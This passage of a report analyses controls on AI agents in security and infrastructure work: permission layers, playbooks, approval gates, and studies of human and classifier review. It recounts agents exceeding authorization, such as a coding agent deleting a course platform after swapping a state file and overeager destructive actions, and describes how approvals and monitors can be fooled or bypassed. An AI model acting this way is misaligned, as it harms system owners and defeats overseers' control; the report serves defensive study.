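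| Tool | The caller's role must include the tool | The role includes TopologyService | A tool the role doesn't include |
| Function | The role must include the operation | The role includes reading port status | "Topology-UpdateConfig", which changes settings |
| Parameter | The data center's name must begin with "dc1-", "dc2-" or "dc3-" | "dc2-east" | "dc7-east" |
| Execution context | There must be an active incident, with no more than 10 devices affected | An open incident and six devices | 40 devices, or a closed incident |

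The request passes all five layers and the tool returns the port status. If the agent then tries to change a setting it has judged to be wrong, the function layer blocks the request. A separate sample role includes the function for changing settings, but its parameter rule blocks any environment whose name begins with "prod-", meaning production.

That last rule blocks by name, so it would miss a production environment called "live-east". The rule for data centers is safer because it lists what is allowed and so rejects any unfamiliar name. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that text pattern matching can't express every restriction they would want.

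They still consider the parameter layer essential, and it produced most of the refusals. An agent allowed to call a harmless-sounding function such as "query devices" could use it to map the entire network. For a security agent, a parameter rule would limit which machines it can isolate. Without one, permission to use the isolation function covers a domain controller as well as a receptionist's laptop.

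The cap of 10 devices needs a precise definition too. If it applies to each request, an agent could isolate 10 machines and then 10 more. Surapani and colleagues identify limits on an agent's cumulative actions as one of the main unsolved problems in controlling agents. The laboratory test of Microsoft Defender shows why these limits matter, since the damage came from the combined effect of disabling 18 accounts.

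The team that runs each tool writes the tool's rules in a file, and another person has to review any change. When Microsoft switched from central control to this arrangement in the fourth month, the median time to change a rule fell from 5.3 days to 0.8. An approved change takes effect within 30 seconds, so teams can quickly correct a rule that blocks legitimate work, but a reviewer's mistake spreads just as fast. Malik and colleagues note that the arrangement depends on each team knowing enough about security to write good rules.

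### The read-only default and the playbook route

Microsoft's agents can read from its core platform and network devices but can't write to either. They reach the devices only through an intermediary service, and even human engineers can connect directly only in an emergency. The agents can write to some less sensitive systems, including those for monitoring data and internal development work, if the individual tool's rules allow it.

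When an agent concludes that a core system needs a change, it hands the job to one of more than 60 playbooks. Each playbook has its own limited write permissions, which Microsoft grants because people have reviewed and tested its code. For configuration changes, elevated access lasts at most eight hours, and an agent can use it only through a playbook. The riskiest production changes need approval from several people, and an agent can't start the approval process.

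A security team could use the same route to isolate a laptop. The agent would investigate the alert but hold no credential that could isolate a machine, so it would request the isolation playbook, giving the laptop's name and the incident number. The playbook would confirm that the machine was a laptop and belonged to the incident, isolate it, and check that the isolation had worked.

The playbook needs those checks because it runs under its own identity, with permissions that the agent lacks, and so can become a confused deputy. If it accepts any machine name that an agent supplies, a manipulated agent can still isolate a domain controller, even though every step runs exactly as reviewed. The playbook therefore has to apply the limits on the person and the agent behind the request as well as its own.

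The quality of the review depends on how the playbooks are made. A companion paper, *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026), describes a system that watches engineers resolve incidents, looks for patterns and turns them into steps with conditions and checks. Microsoft tests these steps against past incidents and updates them as agents use them. At the paper's highest autonomy level, an agent can refine its own procedures. If it could do so without a new review, the main reason for trusting a playbook with write access would disappear.

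The companion paper also describes an "Execution Agent" that applies fixes to infrastructure and adapts when some of them fail. This is hard to reconcile with the rule that agents only read from core systems. Perhaps the Execution Agent works entirely through playbooks, but a fixed playbook leaves little room to adapt.

### The results over eight months

Malik and colleagues report no unauthorized writes in eight months of production use. The system detected 47 attempts to gain extra privileges and blocked them all. It wrongly refused legitimate operations 0.3% of the time, and each check took 3.2 milliseconds on average. Playbooks ran 1,474 times during the measurement period.

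The figures show that detailed checks can run on a live network without slowing it noticeably, and that agents do request things they shouldn't have. Each agent's model is given only the tools on its approved list, but agents regularly tried to use others because they had hallucinated capabilities. Some or all of the 47 attempts may have been errors of this kind rather than attacks. Either way, hiding unapproved tools did not prevent the calls, so the system also had to refuse them.

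The count of zero violations is weaker evidence for the five layers than it appears. Microsoft had barred agents from writing to the most sensitive systems, so an unauthorized write there would have required the access controls themselves to fail. There was no comparison group, such as similar agents working under ordinary roles, so it is impossible to tell how many bad writes the layers prevented. The count can also include only violations that Microsoft detected.

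"Unauthorized" also means against policy, so a mistaken change that the rules allowed would not count. Malik's companion paper reports that the incident-resolution system acted unnecessarily in less than 5% of cases. According to Malik, none of these actions had an impact that customers could see. If the rate were 5% for these playbooks too, about 74 of the 1,474 runs would have been unnecessary, without a single unauthorized write. This is only a rough indication of scale, because the two papers may cover different periods or actions.

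The 0.3% rate of false blocks has a similar limitation. If it applies to all 450 operations that the agents perform each day, the policy wrongly blocks one or two a day, which a team could handle. But the rate presumably leaves out changes that would have been correct but that the policy prohibits agents from making. Those prohibitions slow repairs and create extra work for engineers, which the rate doesn't capture.

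The volume of activity is also unclear. The abstract refers to "thousands of operations daily" by agents and playbooks together, but the results list 450 a day for all the agents, so playbooks would have to account for the rest. If the 1,474 playbook runs were spread over the full eight months, there were about six a day, and each would need to perform some 250 operations to bring the daily total to even 2,000. This is possible if the paper counts every step on every device, or if the measurement period was much shorter. The figure of 450 a day is safer to use when judging how thoroughly eight months of operation tested the controls.

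Refusals declined over the period, which Malik and colleagues attribute to agents learning their limits. But the rules were also changing as the tool teams took them over, and better-written rules would have reduced refusals too.

### What read-only agents give up

The main objection to read-only agents is that they lose much of their value. If an agent identifies an infected laptop in a minute but nobody isolates it for an hour, the agent has saved the analyst some reading, but the intruder still has an hour to act. Malik and colleagues make the same criticism of designs that confine agents to a read-only sandbox.

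An agent's write access can be limited by restricting it to predefined playbooks, which works well for familiar problems. Malik reports that an incident-resolution system resolves more than 90% of incidents without human help when the type of failure is well understood. Unusual failures still go to engineers. This is a significant limitation, because organizations adopted agents partly to handle situations that fixed logic couldn't.

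Restricting an agent to reviewed playbooks may limit security operations less than network operations. Attacks vary a great deal, but the responses are often the same few actions, such as isolating a machine or suspending an account. A team can write and review playbooks for those actions and let the agent work out what happened in each attack. The remaining danger is that the agent picks the wrong target, which a playbook can catch only if its checks cover that mistake.

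### When nobody is signed in

The playbook route doesn't solve the first limitation that Malik and colleagues list, which is that their agents can act only on behalf of a person with an active session. At 3 a.m. there may be nobody whose authority an agent can use. This is a nuisance when a router fails, but it is more serious in security because intruders can choose to attack at night.

Microsoft's commercial Azure SRE Agent, which helps customers run cloud services, faces the same gap. Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent* describes two permission levels. At the "Reader" level, an agent that needs to fix something asks an administrator to lend it their permissions for that operation. This applies even when an incident triggers the agent automatically, so the request can go unanswered if the administrator is asleep. At the "Privileged" level, the agent has its own write access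 to resource groups the customer selects and can take approved actions directly. Customers can remove the agent's access to a whole resource group, but they can't remove individual permissions.

The name "Reader" is also misleading, because every agent gets a role that allows it to close alerts and change monitoring settings. Microsoft recommends assigning this role across the customer's whole subscription. For a security agent, that would be powerful write access, because an attacker who could get the agent to close the right alert would not need to change a firewall rule.

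Letting an agent act under its own authority solves the availability problem. Microsoft gives the example of a background agent that summarizes system events overnight. Without a user's permissions to limit it, however, the agent's access depends entirely on its own role and the context. There is also no person who delegated the work to link to each action. The agent's role therefore needs to be much narrower at night than when an analyst is present, although it is tempting to make it broader.

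A security team can limit an agent's write access according to how serious and reversible each action is. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes standing permissions for routine, low-stakes tasks that are easy to undo, and permissions that adapt to the risk in areas such as critical infrastructure. For example, a team might let an agent use a playbook to isolate up to three laptops overnight while a severe alert is open. Actions on servers and administrators' accounts would still require the on-call engineer.

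That engineer would be too slow for a breakout like the 27-second one CrowdStrike recorded. For an attack that fast, a team could have a fixed detection rule start the playbook without an agent or person involved, and accept that the playbook will sometimes isolate a machine unnecessarily.

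## Which actions should wait for approval, and how is an approval gate built?

Approval slows an agent to the speed of the person approving its actions, so requiring it for every write action loses much of the agent's benefit. Without any approval, though, a mistaken or hijacked agent can use every permission it holds. Most published schemes therefore sort actions by the harm a wrong one could do and require approval only for the more dangerous ones.

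### Three ways to sort actions

*Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* (Huang, 2025), a post for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, presents an alternative to a four-step scale published by Amazon's AWS. On the first step of the AWS scale, an agent only reads. On the second, a person approves every action. On the third, the agent acts by itself once a person has started it, and on the fourth it also decides when to start. Huang objects that this scale mixes an agent's ability to change systems with its autonomy, and proposes a grid that separates them into three types of access (read only, write only, or both) and three levels of autonomy.

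Huang also gives each agent a risk score:

risk = capability (1 to 3) × autonomy (1 to 3)

The scores don't always match Huang's own reasoning. A read-only agent that looks for payment fraud without supervision scores 1 × 3 = 3, while a write-only agent that needs approval for every change scores 2 × 1 = 2. Yet Huang considers the fraud agent safer because it can't change anything. The score also applies to the whole agent, so it is the same whether the agent is isolating a laptop or a domain controller.

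The Security Autonomy Matrix, a planning framework for security leaders, rates each kind of action separately. It has five classes:

- **Read:** looking up data, such as logs or mailboxes
- **Write:** making a change that the agent can reverse by itself
- **Send:** communicating with anyone outside the team
- **Spend:** committing money or computing quota
- **Delete:** removing something that can come back only from a saved copy or by rebuilding it

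For each class, a team chooses one of five levels of autonomy, adapted from the levels for self-driving cars. At level 0 a person does all the work, and at level 1 the agent only advises. At level 2 the agent acts after a person approves each action. At level 3 it acts without approval within set limits and passes exceptions to a person, and at level 4 a person only audits its work afterwards.

Some actions fall into unexpected classes. Isolating a laptop is a write, because the agent can reconnect it. Killing a suspicious program is a delete, because it erases the program's memory, which may hold the only evidence of an attack. Moving a file to quarantine is also a delete, because restoring it requires a stored copy that the product discards after some days. A team can still allow quarantining without approval, but it records the quarantine as a safeguard and still classes the action as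 a delete, in case the quarantine is misconfigured.

This test can be misleading because it considers one action at a time. Disabling an account counts as a write, but a series of such writes can lock out the people who would reverse them, as the SANS student's test of Defender showed.

Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, also considers the environment where the action takes place. The framework is for infrastructure agents that manage Kubernetes clusters, and Podala Narasimha reports no measurements of how well it works.

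| Type of action | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe (read) | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose (draft a change) | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person reviews the draft before it takes effect |
| Act (make a change) | Automatic | Notify a person | Approval |
| Destroy (delete) | Approval | Approval | Forbidden |

The paper's sample policy code is stricter than this table. It holds restarts and similar changes for approval in production but has no rule allowing them elsewhere, so its default refusal would also block them in development. This mismatch is on the safe side, but one in the other direction would let an agent skip an approval the team thought it had required. Teams therefore need to test whether the rules they enforce match their written tiers.

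The table also suits infrastructure teams better than SOCs. Engineers can test a change in development first, but employees' laptops and accounts are all in production, so a SOC that followed the table literally would need approval for every isolation.

### Applying the criteria to security actions

These schemes share four criteria. The first is reversibility, or whether someone can undo the action before the damage spreads, which is a stricter test than whether an undo function exists. The second is blast radius, and the third is whether the action affects production or only a test system. The fourth is whether the agent has read untrusted input (text that an attacker could have written).

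Podala Narasimha explains the fourth criterion with an idea credited to Willison and Meta. An agent is most dangerous when it can do three things in the same session: read text that an outsider may have planted, reach secrets or powerful functions, and send information out or alter a system. Removing any one of these abilities limits the damage. A security operations agent with write access usually has all three, and an approval gate stops it from changing systems on its own.

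Here is how the criteria might apply to four common actions. The last column is a judgement, not a measured threshold.

| Action | Reversibility | Blast radius | Production or test | Untrusted input | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate one employee's laptop | Easy to release, but work may be lost | One person | Production | Likely | Not needed within strict limits |
| Disable an administrator's account | Easy only if another administrator can still sign in | Every system that person manages | Production | Likely | Needed |
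| Turn off an unused firewall rule in a lab | Easy, because the rule is kept | A few engineers | Test | Unlikely in a scheduled review | Not needed |
| Permanently delete an email from every mailbox | Impossible without a saved copy | Every recipient | Production | Certain, because the agent reads the email | Needed |

A team can sometimes avoid the need for approval by choosing an action that is easier to reverse. If the agent moves an email to a recoverable folder, an administrator can restore it after a mistake. In a similar firewall example from the Security Autonomy Matrix, the agent may turn off rules unused for 90 days, but an engineer must approve permanent deletion.

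The firewall example covers only the risk that an application stops working. A rule that blocks traffic may also look unused if nobody has tried to get through for 90 days. Turning it off would open a path for an intruder, and turning it back on wouldn't remove an intruder who had already got in. A team could let the agent turn off unused rules that allow traffic, but require approval before it turns off rules that block traffic.

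### Whether to wait during a fast attack

The main reason to skip approval is that intruders move quickly. CrowdStrike (2026) reports that the average breakout time for criminal intrusions fell to 29 minutes in 2025, and that the fastest was 27 seconds. Huang argues, with an incident-response agent as the example, that attacks require a response in under a second and that waiting for approval could let the attacker succeed.

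CrowdStrike's figures show that an approval gate is too slow for the fastest attacks, but they don't justify removing it for every attack. In an average case, an analyst on duty might have time to approve an isolation. If an alert appears immediately and Google's triage agent handles it with the default settings, the agent waits five minutes and investigates for about one. That leaves 23 minutes of the average breakout time for a decision. But breakout time starts at the first compromise, and the alert may come much later. At night, the request may also wait until somebody wakes up.

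The opposing argument is that containing the wrong system causes an outage. If an agent mistakenly isolates a hospital's medication server, staff lose access to it just as they would in an attack. An attacker could also trigger the isolation on purpose.

Undoing a mistake can also take longer than expected. trackr.live's *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview*, an unsigned blog post, quotes a warning from Microsoft about laptops that send all their traffic through a VPN, an encrypted link to the company network. Once isolated, these laptops can't reach Defender's cloud service, so a command to release them may not arrive. The same post says Defender keeps trying to isolate an offline machine for up to three days. If a laptop caused a false alarm on Friday and then went offline, Defender could therefore isolate it on Monday morning unless someone had cancelled the request.

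### Pre-authorized containment

A common compromise is to approve a narrow type of containment in advance. A person decides which action the agent may take, how many times, on which machines and after what kind of alert. The agent can then act immediately within those limits but must wait for approval to go beyond them.

The Security Autonomy Matrix has a sample entry for isolating machines, with invented numbers. At first, an analyst approves every isolation. After three months of accurate isolations, the team may let the agent isolate up to five workstations per incident without approval if the detection is high-confidence. Isolating a server or a sixth workstation still requires approval from the incident response lead. Two false isolations in a quarter are a reason to require approval for every isolation again. Each permission has an accountable person and an expiry date.

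The limit of five applies to each incident, so a team would also need a limit across all incidents, such as ten isolations an hour.

Microsoft's automatic device isolation, which entered preview in May 2026, is a working example of this approach, although it is only borderline an agent. Microsoft limits it to employplees' workstations that Defender manages. An isolated machine stays connected to security services, and customers can choose other services to keep available. The isolation ends automatically after a set period (iTnews, *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint*), and an operator can end it sooner.

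On critical machines, Microsoft uses specific blocks that stop an attack from spreading without interrupting the work that depends on those machines. For a domain controller, this might mean blocking certain ports and directions of traffic while still letting it check passwords. Microsoft also runs new detectors in an audit mode before releasing them widely, to see what they would have done. A SOC could test its own agent the same way. For a few weeks, it would record every isolation the agent would have made and have analysts check the list.

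The trackr.live post recommends keeping a list of machines that are exempt from automatic isolation, such as a tablet used in surgery, and asking the business to decide what belongs on it. The SOC may not know which machines a department can't work without.

Pre-authorization still requires human judgement, but at an earlier point. A person approves a set of conditions without knowing which laptop the agent will choose. If planted text leads the agent to the wrong laptop, and that laptop meets the conditions, nobody will check the choice before the agent isolates it.

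### What the tiers leave out

Elastic's *The future of governing AI agents* objects that autonomy tiers determine what an agent can do but not how well it does it. An agent that dismisses every alert as a false positive never requests a dangerous action, so it never reaches an approval gate, but it lets every attack through.

This objection also applies to the rule for earning more autonomy. If an agent isolates one obviously infected laptop in three months and ignores 20 other infected ones, every isolation it made was correct. The team has measured its precision, the share of its isolations that were correct, but not its recall, the share of infected laptops that it isolated. To estimate recall, analysts have to examine a sample of the alerts that the agent dismissed.

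Elastic, which sells software for storing and searching security data, recommends measuring the quality of the investigation as well as its result, including whether the agent considered several explanations, found the relevant evidence and based its claims on it. An agent that reaches the right answer through an invented connection between two events may get the next case wrong. The company suggests starting with approval for every consequential action, relaxing that requirement as good evidence accumulates and tightening it again if performance declines.

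Elastic also argues that an agent can keep its track record when the team changes the model, as long as a written investigation method stays the same. This seems optimistic, because a new model may follow the same method less reliably. Elastic calls for checking the new model but presents no data on how well past performance carries over. The Security Autonomy Matrix is more cautious and treats a significant model change as a reason to reconsider the agent's autonomy.

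### Building the gate

Once a team decides that an action needs approval, it has to make sure that the agent carries out only what a person approved. Suppose an agent concludes that an intruder is using a file server and asks to isolate the server. The following steps combine Podala Narasimha's approach with that of *KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026), a design for controlling agents that change infrastructure.

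1. **Freeze the request.** The gate saves the exact action, target and settings so that the agent can't edit them. It identifies the server by more than its name, because someone could delete the server and create another with the same name.
2. **Show the exact change and the evidence.** The approver sees who started the task, the agent's reasons, the exact inputs and a dry run, which previews the effect without causing it. The approver should also be able to open the original logs, because a hijacked agent can write a misleading summary.
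3. **Bind the approval to the request.** The gate calculates a hash, a short string that works like a fingerprint of the request. If anyone changes the target or a setting, the hash no longer matches and the approval is invalid.
4. **Let the approval expire.** A decision based on the evidence at 2 p.m. may be wrong by 6 p.m., when an analyst has already removed the intruder.
5. **Allow one use.** Isolating the server uses up the approval. If someone reconnects the server and the agent wants to isolate it again, it has to make a new request.
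6. **Record the outcome.** The record links the request, the approver and the result. If the gate can't tell whether the action worked, it records the result as unknown.

Grigorev lacked the second step's dry run when he approved Terraform's "destroy" command. A hash alone would not have helped him, because the agent had swapped the state file before he approved the command.

A hash of the command also can't show whether the target has changed since approval. He and Yu therefore include the target's expected version in the request. If the target has since changed, the versions don't match and the target refuses the action. This is safest when the target checks the version and makes the change in a single step, because if the gateway checks first and then sends the command, someone could still change the target in between.

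An approval gate needs two deadlines, one for how long a request can wait for an answer and one for how long an approval stays valid. Defender treats actions awaiting approval as rejected after seven days, according to Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities*. Seven days may be acceptable for a suspicious file, but it's far too long for an attack in progress. During an attack, a request that nobody answers within a few minutes should go to another approver, because rejecting it by default would leave the intruder connected.

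### Why approval needs its own channel

Asking the analyst to type "yes" or click a button in the agent's chat window is the simplest way to get approval, but the response may not come from the analyst. An agent that controls the analyst's browser may be able to click the button itself. If the software looks for approval in the conversation, text planted in a log file might pass for it.

Mouzouni (2026), in *Context Kubernetes*, a design for business agents that use company knowledge, sets three conditions for approving high-stakes actions:

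- The approval channel is outside the environment in which the agent runs.
- The agent can neither read the channel nor write to it.
- The approver confirms their identity with a separate factor, such as a code or fingerprint on a personal phone.

Mouzouni requires confirmation through a separate channel only for the highest of three tiers. An agent can read documents by itself and send an internal message after the user confirms it in the agent's window, but signing a contract requires the separate channel. A few actions, such as dismissing an employee, are off limits to the agent. A SOC could similarly accept a click in the agent's window to close a batch of false alarms, but require confirmation on a phone to disable an administrator's account.

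Mouzouni compared the published documentation of four business agent platforms, from Microsoft, Salesforce, AWS and Google, with the three conditions and found that none met all three. Microsoft's Copilot Studio can send a request by email, which is partly external, but the answer returns to the agent's workflow as text that later steps can read. AWS can enforce policies outside the agent's code, but the user's confirmation returns through the same session as the agent's other messages.

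The survey shows how common it is to mix approval with the agent's other communication, but it doesn't show that an agent can forge an approval on any of these platforms. Mouzouni worked alone from documentation and didn't attack the products. The second condition also combines two risks. An agent that can write to the channel might approve its own request, but one that can only read the answer can't, unless the answer contains a code it can reuse.

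The prototype passed all eight of Mouzouni's tests of its approval channel. The one-time code never appeared in anything the agent could read, and the system rejected 100 wrong codes, expired codes and attempts to reuse a code. However, the separate channel was simulated, so the tests check the software's logic but not whether an attacker could access a real phone.

Mouzouni also compared permission models in five attack scenarios. Ordinary role-based permissions stopped four attacks but let an agent email confidential prices because its role allowed it to send email. The three-tier model stopped all five. It stopped the email by requiring strong approval for that type of action, not by recognizing the prices, so harmless emails of the same type would also have to wait. This is the usual drawback of a gate that checks an action's type but not its content.

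In a SOC, the intruder may also have compromised the approval channel. An intruder who can read an analyst's mailbox may be able to approve a request sent there. If the agent has disabled the analyst's account by mistake, the analyst may be unable to sign in and approve the correction. The channel should therefore work without the accounts and machines that the agent can change.

### The gap between approval and execution

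Even a genuine approval can lead to the wrong action if the system doesn't check it again when the agent acts. He and Yu describe three ways this can happen. An agent approved to take a test server out of service could use that approval on a production database. Two tasks could use the same approval at once if each passes its check before the other records its use. An agent could also repeat a command that had already worked because it lost the reply.

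Retries can cause trouble even for actions that seem safe to repeat. Isolating a laptop that is already isolated changes nothing, but if an analyst has since released the laptop, a delayed retry will isolate it again.

KedgeFlow gives each approval a single-use allowance and keeps the agent away from the credentials for the target. The agent sends its request and a signed permission to a gateway, which works through these steps:

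check the exact request → claim the allowance → get a credential → recheck the current rules → send the command

To claim the allowance, the gateway checks that it is unused and marks it as used in a shared record. Both happen in one indivisible step, so two requests can't both succeed. He and Yu prove that at most one request can claim each allowance under certain conditions, including that all gateways use the same record and nobody restores an older version of it. Restoring the record from last night's backup, for example, could make approvals used today valid again.

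If the reply gets lost, the gateway marks the outcome as unknown and the allowance stays used. The agent can't try again until someone finds out what happened and issues a new approval. The same applies if the gateway claims the allowance but then fails to get a credential, even though it never sent the command. This prevents duplicate changes, but during an attack it could delay the retry of a containment that never took effect.

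He and Yu tested the shared record by having 32 or 128 simultaneous requests compete for each allowance. Across 6,560 attempts, exactly one succeeded for each of the 82 allowances. This test didn't send any commands to a target. In a separate test of the whole path, 32 simultaneous calls with the same approval produced one change and 31 refusals. The gateway also refused requests whose target or settings had changed after approval, and refused a second attempt after a lost reply.

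The results show that the basic logic works, but the test conditions were much simpler than those in a real company. The target was a mock system, everything ran on one workstation, and a script stood in for the hijacked agent. He and Yu did not test crashes of the shared record or a network that splits in two, the failures most likely to make it unclear whether someone has already used an approval. They also did not measure speed under load or how often real agents make such requests.

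In one test with a deliberately permissive policy, the gateway carried out a harmful request to take a server out of service. The request exactly matched a valid approval, so it passed every check. The same problem arises when a person approves a harmful request, because the gate ensures only that an approved action runs once and exactly as approved.

Approvals can also be reasonable individually but harmful together. He and Yu give the example of a service that runs on three servers and needs at least two. Two agents each get approval to take a different server offline while all three are working, and the service fails when both act. KedgeFlow doesn't prevent this, because each agent has its own valid allowance. In a SOC, two analysts could each approve isolating a different domain controller, unaware of the other's decision, and together lock everyone out. To prevent this, the gate would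 have to check each request against other pending approvals, or the target would have to refuse any change that leaves too few servers running.

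## Do people or automated reviewers catch dangerous actions?

An approval gate protects a system only if whoever answers a request notices when it is dangerous. In an experiment with 1,053 people, the participants stopped about one in seven dangerous commands, while an automated reviewer stopped about nine in ten. But an earlier version of that reviewer let through four in five unsafe actions in an independent test with vaguer instructions. All of these studies concern coding agents or personal assistants, and none tested security analysts approving isolations or firewall changes.

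### Anthropic's experiment

Claude Code, the agent that deleted Grigorev's course platform, normally asked for permission before running a command or changing a file. In its "auto mode", a classifier (an AI model that allows or blocks actions) answers most of these requests instead of the user. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presents the research behind Anthropic's decision to start most subscribers' new sessions in auto mode. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode is the built-in starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283.

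Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about permission prompts. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. That command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. The testers blocked only six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, so having a person check every command the classifier allowed would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

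People also blocked fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This decline is usually called approval fatigue, but fatigue can explain only part of the low block rate, since even fresh testers let through about five in six dangerous commands. Anthropic doesn't say whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a random point. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

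In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because most requests are harmless. If five requests in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5%. Anthropic contrasts this with how users treat plans, which describe a whole piece of work before it starts. Users reject 39% of plans, which suggests that they read them more closely than individual prompts. It doesn't prove that they would spot a dangerous step, because they may reject a plan for being clumsy rather than unsafe. A SOC might get more attention from an analyst by asking for one decision on a containment plan instead of ten decisions on its steps, provided the gate then blocks any action outside the plan.

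Many people avoid approval prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have used that setting or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and users' files, and finds that user review was a factor in 105. In 80 of them, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically. In 31, the prompt didn't include enough information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains.

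Users who switch off approval prompts may still be paying attention. Separate Anthropic research, summarized by the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, found that new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They had moved from checking each action to watching the work. This can suit coding, where a developer can often discard a bad edit, but it would have been too slow to save PocketOS's database.

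### How far to trust the result

Anthropic makes both the agent and the classifier, and wants customers to let the agent run for longer without interruption. The testers had nothing of their own at stake, and an analyst who might cut off a hospital's medication server would presumably read a request more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful than usual.

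The choice of commands probably favored the classifier, because its rules target actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment, and clearly dangerous commands tend to be all three. The experiment also has no figures on how often either reviewer blocked safe commands, and a reviewer that refused everything would have scored 100%.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that nobody had explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

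Here, users had chosen their own mode. If they kept manual approval for their riskiest work, sessions in that mode would contain more serious harm even if people and the classifier reviewed equally well. A similar gap appeared at every level of severity, but that doesn't correct for users' choice of mode. The percentages also describe only flagged sessions from accounts that had agreed to share data, so they don't measure how common such harm is overall.

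Despite these results, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and most changes a security operations agent makes are of that kind. The advice is hard to reconcile with a 13.6% catch rate if each review is one of dozens of quick approvals. It makes more sense for a few important requests that the reviewer has time to investigate, but the experiment didn't test that.

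### How the classifier decides

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the system automatically allows read-only actions. It also allows edits to files inside the project folder, because a developer can review them later through version control. It sends most other actions, including shell commands and calls to outside services, to the classifier.

The classifier's first stage makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans toward blocking. If it flags an action, a second stage reviews the same material using step-by-step reasoning and makes the final decision. More than 20 default rules describe what to block, such as mass deletion, disabling logs, searching for credentials and changing shared systems. The classifier also checks whether the user authorized the action. For instance, a request to "clean up my branches" doesn't authorize deleting a batch of them.

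When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the agent must ask a person. If nobody is available, the process stops.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results that tools return. This prevents the explanations from misleading the classifier and keeps instructions planted in the results from reaching it. If a file tells the agent to send passwords to a website, the classifier doesn't receive the file, but it does receive the tool call that attempts to send them. A separate filter scans tool results for planted instructions and adds a warning before the agent reads the results.

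This protection has a drawback that would be serious in a SOC. If a user asks an agent to cancel "my job" and it tries to cancel job abc123, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up that ID or invented it. A security agent's reasons for isolating a particular laptop are almost entirely in tool results, such as login records and lists of running programs. A classifier with this design could flag an attempt to isolate 200 machines, but it would have little basis for detecting that the agent had picked the wrong machine. An investigation that starts from an alert may not include a user message to compare with the action.

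### Error rates on real and invented actions

Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026:

| Test set | Size | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool calls by Anthropic employees | 10,000 | 8.5% wrongly blocked | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| Real "overeager" actions | 52 | 6.6% missed | 17% missed |
| Invented attempts to steal data | 1,000 | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed |

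In an overeager action, the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorized, as the PocketOS agent did. The 17% miss rate is the most relevant to a mistaken security agent, but it comes from about nine misses in only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

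The second stage cuts false blocks by a factor of about 20 but lets more than twice as many overeager actions through. That tradeoff makes sense for a coding agent that makes hundreds of calls in a session. A security agent that made 50 changes a day might do better with the stricter first stage alone. At the same false-block rate, that stage would wrongly block about four changes a day, and an analyst could review each of them.

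Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested it by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of the attacks before Anthropic's changes and 7% afterward. Anthropic had seen some of the attacks used to measure the 7% rate, but the classifier also improved on a set that Apollo had withheld from Anthropic.

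Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection against Anthropic's three newest models in auto mode, and none of 720 attempts succeeded. This is weaker evidence about the classifier, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average even with permission checks off and no added safeguards, which left the classifier almost nothing to catch. Trajectory Labs had also tuned the attacks against an older model, and an attacker who tuned them against the newer ones might do better.

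The developer Simon Willison points out that the August result still leaves 11% of dangerous commands unblocked. Resilient Cyber also reports his broader objection that AI-based defenses are not deterministic. Withholding a permission from an agent blocks the action every time, while a classifier may allow one request and block a similar one.

### An independent test with ambiguous instructions

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode in April on infrastructure work where an agent can easily choose the wrong target. They wrote 128 instructions for four tasks: deleting old code branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and clearing stored files. A typical instruction is to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system where similarly named jobs belong to other people. For each instruction, a fixed policy lists which items the agent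 may change.

The agent attempted 253 changes, of which 142 were unsafe. Auto mode let through 115 of the unsafe changes (81%) and blocked 22 of the 111 safe ones (about 20%).

The 81% miss rate includes actions that the classifier never saw. In 51 of the 115 misses, the agent edited a file inside the project folder, which auto mode allows without a check. The files recorded the state of the simulated system, so removing a line from one had the same effect as running a deletion command. The agent used the file editor because it couldn't find the command it expected, not to evade the classifier. The classifier still missed 70% of the unsafe actions that it did check.

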